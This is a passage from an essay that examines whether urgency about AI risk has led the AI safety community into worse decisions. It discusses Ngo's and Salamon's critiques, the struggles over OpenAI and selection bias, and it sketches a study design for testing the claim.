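Ngo also counts successes. He calls the early rationalist community "a beacon of intellectual clarity" and praises its work on logic, decision theory and the likely behaviour of advanced AI. He still thinks alignment researchers are capable of more clarity and sincerity than any other intellectual community of their size. But these are successes in thinking and writing, and many came before the movement had much money or influence. The opening post includes no hurried decision that turned out well, so it can't show whether hurried decisions usually turn out badly.

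Ngo has also changed his mind about the founding of OpenAI, one of the critics' favourite examples. He used to attribute it to Silicon Valley's bias towards acting quickly. He now calls that reading "absurdly charitable" and blames a bias towards gaining power. If he is right, Altman and Musk would probably have wanted the company even if they had thought there was plenty of time.

Another of Ngo's examples is a failure to act quickly enough. Holden Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007 but did not take them seriously, mainly because few prestigious people endorsed them. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he led, made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Yudkowsky later wrote that it had been a huge mistake not to spend more on alignment while the field was small and unproven, and that no later amount of money could repair the damage. People rarely list failures like this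 because they are more likely to remember a project that collapsed than a grant that nobody made.

Salamon's criticism is much briefer. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), Salamon announced that the Center for Applied Rationality would run workshops again after about five years of quiet. A footnote says that "fear and urgency helped create tricky dynamics" there, but more of the footnote is about a different worry, that the centre had put too much effort into getting large numbers of people to share the same outlook. Salamon thought well enough of the old workshops to bring back many of their classes. In the earlier essay on emergencies, Salamon also allowed that some of the people burning themselves out had better plans than most, so their sacrifice was more likely to be worthwhile. Salamon is fair to the other side, but the footnote's brief mention of urgency isn't enough to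 judge how much harm it did.

A reply to Ngo, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), comes closer to keeping score. Its author lists six struggles over OpenAI:

- Musk's departure
- the company's move to a for-profit structure
- Dario Amodei's departure
- the attempt to fire Altman
- the creation and later destruction of a safety team called Superalignment
- the fight to stop OpenAI from becoming a fully for-profit company

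The author thinks people who cared about safety won only the first and last of six famous struggles at one company. The last win took sustained pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups, along with scrutiny from two state attorneys general, while the attempt to fire Altman collapsed within days. This contrast fits the critics' view of urgency, but six cases from one company are too few to establish a pattern, and the author does not say which of the people involved felt short of time.

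None of these writers compares how often urgent and unhurried decisions fail. If they mean that urgency usually makes decisions worse, they can be accused of choosing cases by their outcome, but some of them are making a different claim.

### When one failure outweighs the successes

A critic can accept that urgent and unhurried actions fail equally often and still object to urgency, because some failures are far worse than others. In the invented example, scoring each success +1 and each failure −1 gives both groups an average of +0.4. If one of the nine urgent failures was a disaster scored at −50, the urgent actions add up to 21 − 8 − 50 = −37, an average of about −1.2, while the unhurried ones still average +0.4. Urgent actions then look much worse, although the failure rates have not changed. Even a score of −13 for the disaster would bring the urgent total down to zero.

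In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) gives a reason to take such disasters seriously. The talk, which he gave in 2024 and published the following March, divides the movement's history into three periods. Until about 2013, people mostly developed ideas. Then they began founding organisations and giving away money in the hope that a few enormous successes would make up for many failures, which some funders call hits-based giving. This approach suits a start-up, which usually risks nothing worse than bankruptcy.

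In the third period, the movement's members influence national governments and the whole AI industry. Someone who shapes regulation at that scale can do as much harm as good, so aiming for a big effect is no longer enough. "You really need to make sure the impact is positive," Ngo said.

Ngo's main warning is environmentalism. He claims that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he credits them with directing a lot of money towards solar energy. He worries that AI safety advocates could do similar damage, for instance by blocking open-source models, which might stall research into how models work on the inside. Ngo told his audience to take his claims about environmentalism at about 80% strength. The claim about nuclear power probably needs a larger discount, since people also burned coal and oil for many other reasons.

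This is a good argument for checking the direction of an effect before trying to make it larger. It applies to urgency only if people who feel short of time check less carefully. That is plausible, but Ngo does not try to prove it. Environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power for decades, so if they were wrong, they had plenty of time to notice.

Ngo's talk comes closest to addressing urgency when he says that people driven by guilt and "heroic responsibility" should not be in charge of very sensitive decisions. He would prefer people who do the right things for the right reasons. Raemon, commenting on the talk, objected that telling people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do.

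The argument from disasters is also weaker because three-quarters of the 40 actions were urgent. Even if every action had the same small chance of ending in disaster, a single disaster would have a 75% chance of coming from an urgent one. Defenders of urgency can also make the reverse argument. If one of the urgent successes had prevented a catastrophe and scored +50, and none of the failures was a disaster, the urgent actions would average about +2. Nobody has shown either that AISI prevented a catastrophe or that the founding of OpenAI caused one. Ngo himself is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

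Critics have a stronger case when a step is irreversible, because caution then makes sense even without knowing whether urgency makes disasters more likely.

### Explaining a single mistake

Critics do not need to know how often urgent action fails if they can show how urgency caused a particular mistake. An investigator who finds a cracked bolt in a crashed aircraft can explain the crash without surveying every flight that landed safely.

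In the second post of *What just happened*, Ngo tries to do this for the companies that built today's leading models. He examines an argument some safety researchers made for progressing sooner. They said that if everyone held back, easy improvements would pile up into an "overhang", and somebody would later exploit them all at once, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. According to Ngo, different people used this argument to defend speeding up different things, such as algorithms, investment and public awareness of what AI could do, and between them they found a safety reason for accelerating almost every part of AI development.

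He also traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a project that let a language model browse the internet. Several researchers joined WebGPT because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. OpenAI later reused much of the code and many of the ideas for ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into the field.

Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and successes elsewhere, however many, would not refute an account like this. But it is better evidence about self-serving arguments than about urgency. Ngo thinks many of these people wanted to do something that felt important. He suggests several possible reasons, including feeling that they needed to have an impact, fear of not fulfilling their potential, and the attraction of money and prestige. He admits that it is hard to know why any particular person accepted a given argument.

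Explaining a single case also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on good sample conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe. He points out that OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a model trained with feedback over answers from a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples.

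A commenter on Ngo's first post suggested a simpler explanation for the whole history, that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe. If so, people working on both would have made more progress on capability no matter how calm they felt, and it isn't clear that they made a mistake.

Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* describes a process that would be easier to check. Worried people try to gain control over others, their attempts backfire, and the setbacks worry them more, so they try to gain still more control. A researcher with one organisation's emails and minutes could see whether these things happened in that order.

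Even someone interested in only a few cases should look at some that turned out differently. Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that researchers who study cases closely need to worry about selection bias whether or not they want to generalise. An investigator who has only seen crashed aircraft might blame a crack that most safe aircraft also have.

Theda Skocpol's book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, which Geddes discusses, partly guards against this. Skocpol also looked at Prussia, Japan and Britain at times when they faced some of the same pressures but had no comparable revolution. A critic of urgency could likewise compare the attempt to fire Altman with a decision that another board made well under similar pressure.

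### Did the people who moved fast feel urgency?

Critics can also say that many of the fast successes had nothing to do with the urgency they criticise, which is the belief that little time remains before AI becomes dangerous. Hogarth seems to have held that belief in 2023, but Sunak had a summit to prepare and an election coming, and the opponents of the ban on state AI laws hurried because the Senate was about to vote. If Sunak and those opponents would have moved just as fast with advanced AI decades away, their success is little evidence of whether the belief helps or harms.

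This is a fair reply as long as critics hold the failures to the same standard. A critic who leaves out AISI because Sunak was thinking about a summit should also leave out the founding of OpenAI if Altman was thinking about power. The attempt to fire Altman counts only if the directors rushed because they thought dangerous AI was close, not because a boardroom dispute had reached a crisis.

Small changes in who counts as urgent can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a critic reviews the 21 urgent successes in the invented example and decides that the people behind five of them were merely quick. Moving those five to the unhurried group leaves nine failures among 25 urgent actions (36%) and three among 15 unhurried ones (20%), which makes urgency look dangerous. If the critic had examined the failures as sceptically, some of those would probably have moved too, and the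 difference might have vanished.

### What a fair test would involve

To test the general claim, researchers could do for urgency roughly what Geddes did for labour repression, first fixing the list of actions before looking at any results. For example, they might take every AI safety grant that a few large funders made between 2015 and 2023, or a random sample if there were too many. Funders' records include forgotten projects, and applications that funders turned down or delayed would give some idea of what is lost by waiting. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases and found that the rules differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid conclusions about causes.

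Next, two people would independently score how urgent each project felt to those involved, using only emails, minutes and applications from the time. Later interviews would be less reliable, because someone who knows a project failed may remember more panic than there was. The scorers would need written criteria like Geddes's. For example, a project might get 1 if nobody mentioned a shortage of time, and 4 if people said little time remained before AI became dangerous and skipped a normal step for that reason. They would record the project's actual speed separately, in days.

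Other people, who had not seen these scores, would then judge the results. Geddes had an advantage because the World Bank had already measured economic growth and had no stake in the theory. AI safety has no such measure, so the judges would have to compare what each project achieved with its organisers' stated goals. They would also rate any serious harm separately, so that one disaster could count for more than several disappointments. Before the judges read the files, somebody would have to remove any signs of haste. This would not work for the founding of OpenAI, which every judge would recognise, but it could work for a small research grant.

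A higher failure rate among urgent projects would still not prove that urgency was to blame. People often feel most pressed when a problem is hard, and hard projects fail more often anyway. Suppose that hard projects fail 40% of the time and easy ones 10%, whether or not anyone feels hurried. If 20 of the 30 urgent actions are hard and all ten unhurried ones are easy, nine urgent actions and one unhurried one will fail on average. The failure rates are then 30% and 10%, even though urgency made no difference. The judges would therefore need to rate each project's difficulty from its original plan, so that researchers could compare urgent and unhurried projects of similar difficulty.

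The test would need many more than 40 cases. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 350 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 40%. Grant records might include that many, but there will never be enough famous decisions. Several hundred ordinary projects might include no disasters, so the test could show whether urgency makes everyday decisions worse without resolving Ngo's worry about rare, enormous mistakes.

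A smaller study would be a cheap way to start. In his talk on the movement's three periods, Ngo said he planned to offer perhaps $2,000 to $5,000 for good accounts of what the movement could learn from its own experience. One example was why effective altruists had not foreseen how important malaria vaccines would become, even though malaria was one of their main causes. If a funder paid for similar accounts of 20 decisions drawn at random, some would probably describe people who felt very short of time and chose well.
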